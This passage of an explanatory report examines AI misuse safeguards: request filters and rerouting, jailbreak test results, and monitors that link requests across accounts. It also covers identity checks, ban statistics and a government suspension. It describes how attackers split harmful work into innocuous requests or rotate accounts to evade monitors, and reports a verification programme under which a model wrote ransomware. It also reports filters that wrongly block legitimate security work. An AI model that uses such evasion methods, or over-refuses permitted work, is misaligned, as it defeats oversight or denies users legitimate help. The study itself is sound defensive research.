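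The most useful outside result for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

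Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra, with more information about the filter's decisions than a customer would have, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. To qualify, an attack had to obtain forbidden help, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability the attack had preserved. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced some help with exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and the company says it has since acted on them. OpenAI is the source for what the testers found, as it is for SecureBio's result.

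Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 similarly describes the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5 has filters for four subjects: offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, distillation attempts, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Anthropic usually reroutes a flagged request instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Claude Opus 5 answers the biology requests and the older Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity ones. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. API customers have to set up rerouting themselves, and until they do, a flagged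 request stops.

Rerouting makes a mistaken flag less harmful, because a student who asks about viruses still gets an answer, though from a slightly weaker model. Anthropic can therefore set a stricter threshold than it could if every flag led to a refusal. An attacker whose request is flagged can also get any help that the weaker model provides and its own filters allow. According to the system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the filter sends those tasks to Opus 4.8.

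For one of the four subjects, building frontier models, Anthropic at first intended to make Fable less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, recorded the outcry that followed and the company's apology in June, when it made this safeguard visible too. A hidden downgrade would have been especially hard on honest users, who could not have known whether a bad answer was caused by the filter wrongly flagging their request.

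OpenAI's filter for Astra works in two tiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model trained to apply the policy checks those and blocks the answers it classifies as too risky. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds probes. When a probe is triggered, the answer stops appearing while another check determines whether it is harmful, and resumes if it isn't. The model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

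How often the filters interrupt ordinary sessions is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence and some work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but it gives no rate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retuning Fable's biology filter in August 2026 cut biology-related reroutings by about 85% in the company's own tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September. Without the earlier rates, these percentages don't show how often the filters still interrupt sessions.

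*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the early version of the filter prevented several outside organisations from fully evaluating Fable, because the model refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Benchmark tasks are harder and more technical than most people's requests, so these results are weak evidence of how the filter affected the average session, but they suggest that it often interfered with some kinds of legitimate work.

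### Why cybersecurity is the hard case

A stricter threshold blocks more legitimate work when harmful and legitimate requests look alike. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent in quantity, so a filter for chemical weapons can catch most such requests without blocking much legitimate work. In cybersecurity, a defender who has found a flaw often tests how serious it is, and whether the repair works, by writing the same exploit an attacker would use to break in.

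Suppose 950 defenders and 50 attackers ask for a working exploit. If the two groups word their requests alike, the filter will give both the same spread of scores. A threshold that blocks 90% of the attackers will then block 90% of the defenders too, stopping 45 attackers and 855 defenders. A lenient threshold that blocks 10% of each group stops five attackers and 95 defenders. A better classifier can't help, because the request doesn't reliably show who owns the target.

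OpenAI's measurements come close to this extreme. The company tested Astra on tasks typical of defensive work, including writing trial exploits. The model completed 2.4% of the exploit tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to verified defenders. On simulated attacks of the kind companies commission against their own networks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The standard safeguards include refusals trained into the model as well as the filter, so the difference isn't due to the filter alone. Still, OpenAI has evidently decided to stop nearly all of this work for ordinary customers and to make exceptions based on who the customer is. It wrote before the launch that it expected "more friction than we ultimately intend".

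Anthropic's billing rules also imply that its cybersecurity filters make mistakes more often than its biology, distillation and model-building filters. Anthropic charges for requests that those last three refuse before any answer appears, explaining that false positive rates are lowest in those categories. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals at that stage.

A provider can block less legitimate work without missing more misuse only by improving the classifier, and outsiders cannot easily tell an improved classifier from a more lenient setting. The 85% fall in Fable's biology reroutings may reflect both. Anthropic says the model will now help with a wider range of biology, so at least part of the change was a decision to permit more. Judging the trade-off would require the number of harmful requests missed before and after the change, measured on the same test.

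### From test sets to real users

A laboratory detection rate applies only to the attacks tested. Sharma and colleagues report that 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, but they generated the prompts themselves, and no one knows how closely these resemble what malicious customers send. Real attackers choose their attempts after seeing what fails. If one finds a method that works and shares it, the success rate among those who use it could approach 100% without changing the laboratory figure.

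Live traffic has the opposite problem. Cunningham and colleagues could count how many real requests their filter would have refused, but they had no independent record of which were malicious. The 0.05% therefore includes both correct and mistaken refusals, and it doesn't measure the misuse that the filter missed. Because nearly all users are harmless, 0.05% is still a fair approximation of the rate of wrong refusals per request. It is half the rate assumed in the earlier base-rate example, which counted users rather than requests.

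Some groups of users can also be wrongly refused far more often than the average. If 1% of requests came from chemists and the filter wrongly refused 5% of those and nothing else, the overall rate would be 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. A security team deciding whether to rely on Astra or Fable needs the rate for security teams, which may be a hundred times the rate for all users.

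Providers have some advantages in the real world that they lack in laboratory tests. Real attackers have no automatic grader, for example, and a dangerous project has many steps, as Sharma and colleagues point out. Their best participant got answers to six of ten questions, which they treat as a 60% chance of full help at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of full help at all of ten steps is 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, since an approach that works on one question often works on the next. The calculation also ignores partial answers, which an experienced chemist could complete without the model.

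All of these tests measure whether a filter recognises a single harmful exchange. They don't cover misuse spread across several requests that are each permitted, which OpenAI lists among the threats to Astra.

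## Controlled tests of monitoring across many requests

### Why a provider needs an account's history

Someone who wants a remote job under a false identity might ask a model to draft a cover letter and, a few days later, to suggest answers to interview questions. Many honest applicants ask for the same things. A request filter can't tell this person from an honest applicant because the false identity doesn't appear in either request. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from a report on real misuse. Misuse can be just as hard to detect in a technical project when each part is an ordinary programming or laboratory question.

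Memory helps a monitor because weak evidence adds up, as repeated flags did in the base-rate example. If malicious users are only twice as likely as innocent ones to send a certain kind of request, about twenty independent requests of that kind raise the odds that a user is malicious from one to a million to roughly even. A monitor with no memory can use the evidence from only one request at a time. If the user sends each of the twenty requests from a different account, a monitor that keeps a separate record for each account does no better.

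Monitors can do quite well when the whole project takes place in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. One measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on tasks that a user had split into innocuous steps. The benchmark also measures whether a monitor flags the harm after the agent's first harmful step but before the agent completes the goal.

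### A benchmark for per-user detection

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wanted to test monitoring over a user's whole history, but found existing question sets unsuitable. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set on dangerous knowledge, and users don't need to hide a project if the model will answer directly. In their paper, a later version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, the researchers therefore looked for forbidden questions hard enough that a weak model does better with a strong model's help.

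The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from the existing set into more harmful ones. From about 4,800 candidates, they kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer. Of those, they kept the 1,227 that Claude models refused, then removed every question that two weaker models could usually answer. This left 50 questions in biology, and the same method produced another 15 in cybersecurity. The starting figure of 4,800 is uncertain because an appendix describes three rounds of generation that add up to 7,500 biology candidates. The researchers treated agreement among the strong models as a proxy for correctness, so experts may disagree with some of the answers marked correct.

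GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when the researchers asked directly and about 50% when they spread the work over several requests. The direct score is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options because refusals counted as wrong answers. The gain was smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly.

How much GPT-5 helps an attacker also depends on which other models the attacker can use. On its own, Qwen2.5-7B, the weak model in the main test, did little better than guessing. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that anyone can download, answered 73% of the biology questions correctly unaided, and help from GPT-5 didn't raise its score. In the substitution formula, r is close to one for an attacker with that model, so even a perfect monitor on GPT-5 would prevent little.

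The researchers first tested detection with Llama Guard, a downloadable request filter. After they retrained it on examples of the attacks, it reached an AUC of 0.89 on jailbreaks but only 0.76 on the split-up requests. They then built a detector that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and has a language model read them together. Ordinary use can push important requests off a simpler list of the most recent ones. With Llama-3-70B as the model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a stronger model would probably do better still.

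An AUC of 0.86 can still mean many false flags. When the researchers set the per-user detector to catch 90% of the malicious cases, 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. That share stayed fairly steady as harmful requests went from one in ten to one in 4,000. For a detector that judged requests one at a time, the share fell from about 16% to almost zero. Keeping a history therefore helped a lot when harmful requests were rare.

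The paper also lists "false positive rates" of 81% to 87% for the per-user detector at this setting. In every row, however, the figure is exactly 100% minus the share of flags that were correct, so it measures the share of flags that were wrong. The base-rate formula uses the share of innocent users flagged, which we can't calculate from these figures without knowing how many of the test users were malicious. If one in ten were, then catching 90% of them with 18.7% of flags correct would mean flagging about 43% of innocent users. No provider could suspend accounts on that basis, though it might use the score to choose which accounts to examine more closely.

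### The assumption of a stable account

The per-user detector works only if the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account or other stable identifier. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, but they argue that each new account takes time to set up and may need a new payment method. They add that providers could borrow identity checks from banking, and that switching accounts may produce unusual patterns that a provider can detect. They also point out that Anthropic disrupted a real espionage campaign partly by finding and banning the accounts involved.

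These replies are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test any of them. The first restates the cost-per-request formula. Changing accounts before the detector reaches a verdict raises the cost of each request, which will stop only some people. The espionage case is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the paper concedes, Anthropic didn't say how the activity was distributed across identities. The case shows that providers can ban linked accounts, but not how often they fail to link them.

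### Grouping conversations with Clio

If one person sends requests through many accounts, the provider has to compare conversations from different customers. That raises a privacy problem, since most of those customers have done nothing wrong. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to study conversations in bulk without having staff read them.

Clio first has a model summarise what each conversation is about, leaving out private details. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups similar embeddings together. A model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of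 too few. A final check removes descriptions that still reveal something private. Analysts see the remaining groups on a map and can colour them by measures such as a safety classifier's scores.

Clio was 94% accurate at recovering the categories of 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Price is not a great obstacle, since a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

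Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam with the free version of Claude, and banned them. No single conversation would have revealed the network. But the 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, and a group of conversations about the same subject, such as cover letters, may be innocent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that Anthropic published no measurements of how well Clio detects coordinated abuse. Clio's privacy rules also set a minimum group size, and one person using three accounts would probably fall below it. Clio is better suited to finding large campaigns, or kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for, than to catching one careful person.

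### Linking accounts as requests arrive

Clio sorts conversations after the fact, but Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups requests in real time. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score, and the system then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse. About 99% of requests skip this last step and are barely delayed.

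The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, among recorded conversations from coding and web tasks. The table compares their system with a monitor that sees one conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor sees | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
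| 10 | Related conversations across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Related conversations across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Comparing accounts clearly helped, and it caught attacks about 30% earlier. However, an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, and an attacker might get around a single refusal. Both monitors also did worse as harmless traffic grew, and a ratio of 100 to one is far from one malicious user in a million. At a false positive rate of 1.5%, a provider with 1.2 billion weekly users, each having one conversation a week, would wrongly refuse 18 million conversations a week.

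Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests could end up in different groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous but innocent examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response to both problems. They also found, to their surprise, that the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse similar wording across accounts.

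Distillation campaigns also use many accounts, and they send enough requests that statistical methods might detect them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a whole window of traffic with normal use, since each request may look plausible on its own. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested this method and several new ones on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Khilar inserted campaigns of 50 accounts and tested whether monitoring could find them from the requests alone, without payment details or network addresses.

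Khilar tested three versions of the monitor on 17 weeks of data set aside during its design. They detected simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. In earlier tests, methods that examined one account at a time had caught almost nothing. But the 50 campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts monitored. Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low when they made up 2.5% or less, and they would make up 0.05% of the accounts on a service with 100,000.

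The difficulty is that innocent people coordinate as well. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and companies send templated requests from several accounts. When Khilar simulated honest teams testing a model from three or ten accounts, one version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. A simple bound explains why better statistics won't solve this. Let π be the share of weeks in which an innocent group behaves exactly like the campaign, and α the share of weeks in which the provider will tolerate a false alarm. Then

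highest possible detection rate = α / π

If α is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of ten, no monitor that relies only on the requests can detect the campaign more than 10% of the time. A reseller that forwards real customers' requests may be the extreme case, since its traffic could look just like theirs, but Khilar didn't simulate one.

Requests are much more useful once the provider has other evidence. In one test, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts already identified, as a provider might have from shared payment details, and recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts in total. The test used favourable thresholds and a known campaign size, so a real investigation would do less well. Still, the result suggests starting a search from an identified account rather than expecting to find the whole network from its questions alone.

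In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, without reliable links between identities, even an ideal monitor cannot both keep wrongful blocks rare and give lasting protection against people who keep trying. They also tested *TwinGate* (2026), a monitor designed for traffic that a provider can't tie to accounts, on which Sun was also lead author. *TwinGate* had outperformed several simpler methods in its own paper's tests, but under strict limits on wrongful blocks it stopped none of the attacks.

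### What artificial traffic can establish

In all these experiments the researchers planted the attacks, so they know what a monitor missed, which nobody can know for live traffic, and they can run two monitors on the same requests. The table's 11-point advantage from comparing accounts is therefore useful, even if neither monitor would catch the same percentage of attacks on a real service. Artificial tests are also good at exposing failure. A monitor that can't find 50 accounts with a known pattern among 2,000 is unlikely to find a smaller, less familiar network among millions.

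Controlled tests can't measure the base rate of misuse, because the researchers choose it. They also understate false positives if the harmless traffic is too easy to tell apart from misuse. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues drew their harmless traffic from coding and web tasks, which probably include little security work that resembles an attack, so the 1.5% false positive rate in the table may be too low for a provider with many security teams as customers.

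Generated text can also contain accidental clues that make a detector look better than it is. In the data that Sun and colleagues made, all the harmless requests meant to match the attack steps began with the same 162-character passage, left over from how the researchers had produced them. A simple word-based classifier distinguished the harmless requests from the attack steps almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. After the researchers deleted the passage, its AUC fell to 0.49, no better than chance.

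Inserting attacks into real conversations, as Khilar did, avoids some of this. But WildChat records consumer chats rather than API traffic, and Khilar had to treat each scrambled network address as one account, which merges people who share a connection. Khilar's measure of coordination among ordinary users also roughly doubled between two periods of the same collection, enough to change which campaigns a monitor could detect. Only a provider can measure this on its own service, and Khilar has published a script for doing so.

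## Identity checks, tiered access and account bans in practice

Khilar's search for distillation networks worked best when it started from accounts that a provider had already identified in some other way. One way is to ask users for an identity document, which Anthropic began doing with some users of its chatbot, Claude, in April 2026.

### Anthropic's document checks

Anthropic requires selected users to present a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also require a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, it accepts only the original document and rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs and student cards. Someone verifying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that the privacy policy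 allows for a template of the user's facial geometry, so the selfie presumably makes a stolen document harder to use.

An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. As the "data controller", Anthropic decides how Persona uses them and how long it keeps them. Anthropic's staff can look at the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or train its models on them. It will hand over identity data where the law requires it.

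Anthropic has given several explanations of whose identity it checks. In April a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases where activity looked fraudulent or abusive, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). In June, before a new privacy policy took effect on 8 July, another spokesperson told reporters that the checks were for a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal. The company's help page is broader. Users may see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, or during "routine platform integrity checks". These explanations can all be true, but they leave a user who gets the prompt unsure whether Anthropic suspects them of anything.

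Some users objected immediately. According to Sostav's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей*, which relays a MediaPost report, one user, Jose Enrique Ortiz Colon, is suing under an Illinois law on biometric data and hopes to represent other residents of the state. He alleges that Anthropic made him upload his driving licence to get his account back and then photographed him through his device's camera, without first telling him how long it would keep the data. Deleting such images quickly limits what a thief could steal from Persona, but it may also stop the provider from recognising a banned person who returns with the same document.

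When a provider checks only some accounts, a blocked user can also get around the ban by opening another account. The founder of a Russian software company told Kommersant (*Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль*, 2026) that when Anthropic blocked one of his employees, the employee registered a new account and kept working. In the cost-per-request formula, C was a few minutes of the employee's time.

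### Russian passports and the regional rules

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia or China. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's rules exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered in one (along with their employees, wherever they work), and companies controlled by people or organisations from one. Russian media reported these rules as a new ban in November 2026. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, found that the list of supported countries hadn't changed since May and that the rule on companies dated from the previous year, when Anthropic announced it in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

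Citizenship isn't among the criteria, but in October 2026 several Russian passport holders complained that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a customer who said he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Anthropic had charged him for another month two days before the ban. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" that he had broken its usage policy but didn't name the rule.

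Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the bans. Their timing strongly suggests that the passports were the cause, but Anthropic may have asked these people for documents because it already distrusted their accounts for other reasons. People in Russia commonly reach Claude through a VPN, which hides their location, and pay through intermediaries. A lawyer interviewed by Kommersant thought that Russians were being caught in a wider campaign against these practices. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* noted that one of the complainants appeared to be in Russia, where the rules do exclude him.

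Some Russian and Chinese passport holders passed the check, so there was probably no blanket ban on either nationality. It is much less clear how many failed. UA.News' *Nearly 90% of Russian users have lost access to Claude* reports estimates by Ivan Kopylov of the Russian company MWS AI. He estimated that Anthropic had blocked about nine in ten active Russian accounts or sent them for checks, and that fewer than 5% of those who submitted documents passed. He based this on market contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying users, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. Even if he is right, most of these users may have been in Russia, in which case the low pass rate would show Anthropic enforcing its regional rule and would be little evidence of how it treats Russians abroad.

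One case suggests enforcement is inconsistent. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* describes a user who said he worked from Russia through a VPN. He lost his account right after showing his passport, appealed, and got it back about three hours later. If both men's stories are accurate, Anthropic readmitted a user its rules exclude, while shutting out another they appear to allow.

A passport is poor evidence of whether someone is breaking a rule about location, employment and ownership. Suppose Anthropic checked and banned 1,000 holders of Russian passports, of whom 800 were in Russia and 200 lived and worked legitimately elsewhere. Four in five bans would be correct, a far higher share than for any of the filters in the earlier examples. But all 200 Russians abroad would be wrongly banned, a false positive rate of 100% for that group.

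Blocking access by region has similar problems. Izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні* reports that Anthropic excluded five Ukrainian regions in full, without separating Russian-occupied areas from Ukrainian-controlled ones. People in the cities of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, which Ukraine holds, also lost access.

### The suspension of Belo

Anthropic also shuts down companies' accounts by mistake. Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine financial technology firm Belo, said that Anthropic shut down more than 60 of the firm's accounts without warning. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that staff lost their conversation histories and connections to other software, and could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic later restored access, which Molina credited to the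 attention his complaint had attracted on X. He wrote that the shutdown had apparently been a false positive.

We have only Molina's side of this, but the notice he published has almost the same wording as the letter to the user in Georgia. Anthropic told both recipients that automated systems had detected a large number of suspicious signals and that its staff had then reviewed them. In Belo's case the review evidently didn't prevent the mistake. So a notice of this kind is weak evidence that anyone examined the case closely, and it gives an innocent customer nothing specific to rebut.

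Belo's case also shows that judging linked accounts together can harm legitimate companies, whose accounts are linked too. A single wrong decision stopped more than 60 people there from working with Claude. An employer can limit the damage by paying for a second provider, though Molina pointed out that this means more training and conversation histories split between two services.

### What ban counts measure

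Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, when it received 35,000 appeals. Bans then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its July update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded | Success rate |
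|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. This could be because Anthropic made more mistakes per ban or because it became more willing to correct them, but the table doesn't show which.

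It also doesn't show how many people Anthropic wrongly banned. About 97% of banned accounts never produced an appeal. If all of those bans were right, the only wrongful bans were the 42,000 overturned on appeal in six months. If they were wrong as often as the appealed bans proved to be, the total was about 1.2 million. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, because someone running thousands of automated accounts has little reason to appeal. But neither figure is a strict limit, since Anthropic can reject valid appeals and some innocent people don't bother to appeal.

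The 11.4 million bans cover very different offences, including breaches of the terms of service and the regional rules, and Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown. This is one reason the total is a poor measure of prevented misuse. In its reports from 2025, the company described enforcement only of its usage policy, so the later figures may include some bans that the earlier ones left out. Serious misuse is probably a tiny part of the total. If one user in a million meant to do severe harm, as in the earlier example, a service with a few hundred million users would have a few hundred such people.

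The figures also count accounts rather than people. For example, two providers might each attract 1,000 spammers. The first lets anyone sign up with an email address, and each spammer has ten accounts banned before giving up, so it reports 10,000 bans. The second asks for a passport, which puts off 900 of them, and it bans the other 100 once each. It reports a hundredth as many bans but has probably prevented more spam.

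Even a correct ban prevents little harm if the person moves to an equally useful service, as the substitution formula implies. A ban also prevents less harm if it comes after the tenth harmful answer rather than the first. To judge how much harm a provider prevented, we would want to know how many distinct people or networks it stopped, what they were doing, how far they had got and how many came back.

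Anthropic's child-safety figures are a little more informative because they are broken down by detection method. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives them. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. The figures don't show how much material both methods missed.

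### Verification for security professionals

Checks on suspicious accounts mostly affect people who didn't ask for anything special. Verification programmes work the other way round, because the customer applies.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), who works in offensive security, describes how he joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in April 2026. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that Git, a widely used program for managing code, runs automatically. A filter blocked the request. In the error message, Anthropic invited him to apply to the programme and suggested switching to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, if the refusals continued. Blocked users therefore had a substitute from Anthropic itself, though a weaker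 one.

Anthropic approved Helton a few days later for "dual-use" work, which can serve both attackers and defenders. He was still not supposed to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, but Claude Code wrote some when he tried. Helton concluded that the vetting wasn't very robust and that the remaining limits were more of a suggestion than a security control. This is one person's experience with one model in April, so it doesn't establish how Anthropic treats other applicants or what its newer models would do. But if approval loosens the filter this much, preventing misuse depends heavily on the provider choosing the right people and watching what they do afterwards.

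In OpenAI's published tests, GPT-6 Astra completed most exploit-writing tasks with a verified defender's access and almost none without it. These tests measure how much a user gains by passing the check. Helton's post is about how hard it is to pass a different company's check for a different model, so we can't use the two to judge whose programme is better. For that we'd need to know what share of applicants each company turns away and how many of the users it approves later misuse their access.

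The case for such programmes is still fairly strong. In the earlier example, a filter couldn't tell the requests of 950 defenders from those of 50 attackers. If a verification programme approved 95% of the defenders and 20% of the attackers, about 900 defenders and ten attackers would get the help they wanted, compared with 95 defenders and five attackers under the strict filter. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the five extra attackers can do with a nearly unrestricted model.

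Helton compares the programme with what banks do under "know your customer" rules, which is to establish who a customer is, learn what that customer's normal activity looks like, and examine high-risk customers more closely. His experience suggests that Anthropic had started to establish who its customers were but was weak at examining the high-risk ones. He also wonders whether the company wanted to limit misuse or to protect itself against lawsuits over AI-assisted break-ins. A check designed mainly for legal protection might collect a lot of paperwork and still be easy to fool.

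### Releases limited to selected organisations

A provider can hand-pick the customers for its most capable models. Anthropic first offered Mythos only to organisations it had selected, partly through Project Glasswing, an initiative to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It made Fable generally available later. An invited company is easier to vet than an individual who submits a passport, because the provider can speak to the company's managers and sign a contract with it. Monitoring is also more accurate when there are fewer users.

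The provider vets an organisation, but the organisation's employees and contractors type the requests. An outsider who takes over one of their accounts gets whatever access it has. Helton's post begins with a break-in of this kind. Attackers breached the company Context.ai, used it to reach the work account of an employee at the cloud company Vercel, and from there got into Vercel's own systems. Helton doesn't connect this break-in to Mythos. He says access to Mythos is restricted "except for when it's not", but he doesn't describe a case, so his remark doesn't confirm that anyone used the model without permission.

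Mythos and Fable share one underlying model, so someone who completely defeated Fable's filters would have much of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers, without being vetted. The restriction on Mythos is therefore only as strong as the safeguards on Fable. In June 2026 the US government decided it didn't trust those safeguards.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export controls, the rules that limit which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

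According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the administration cited national security and feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Most of what is publicly known about the suspected jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play it down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that a demonstration had found a few minor, already known weaknesses, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

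If that description is accurate, the dispute was partly about what counts as a failure. Anthropic had expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, hoped to make broad ones take a great deal of effort to find, and relied on monitoring and 30 days of stored data to catch whatever got through. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release anything. The government could reply that it can't wait for proof of a broad jailbreak, since by then someone may have used it. Without the government's evidence, it's hard to say whether this case justified such caution.

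Anthropic said it cut off all customers because of the order's scope. It didn't explain why it couldn't exclude only the foreigners, but it probably didn't know which users they were. Its document checks had begun only two months earlier and covered a small number of accounts. A regional block wouldn't have been enough, because the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including, for example, a French engineer in California. If a government wants to control access by nationality, the provider has to check every user's documents or shut down the service.

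Officials eased the order in stages. In late June they let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that they had also lifted the controls on general access. The suspension had lasted 18 days. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns.

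Anthropic had complained that the order followed no transparent legal process, and in October it circulated a draft law that would create one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The evidence Anthropic described in June would presumably have fallen well short of that threshold.

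### The privacy objection and the case for narrow checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposes broad legal requirements for AI companies to identify their customers. Many of its objections also apply to Anthropic's document checks, which are company policy rather than a legal requirement.

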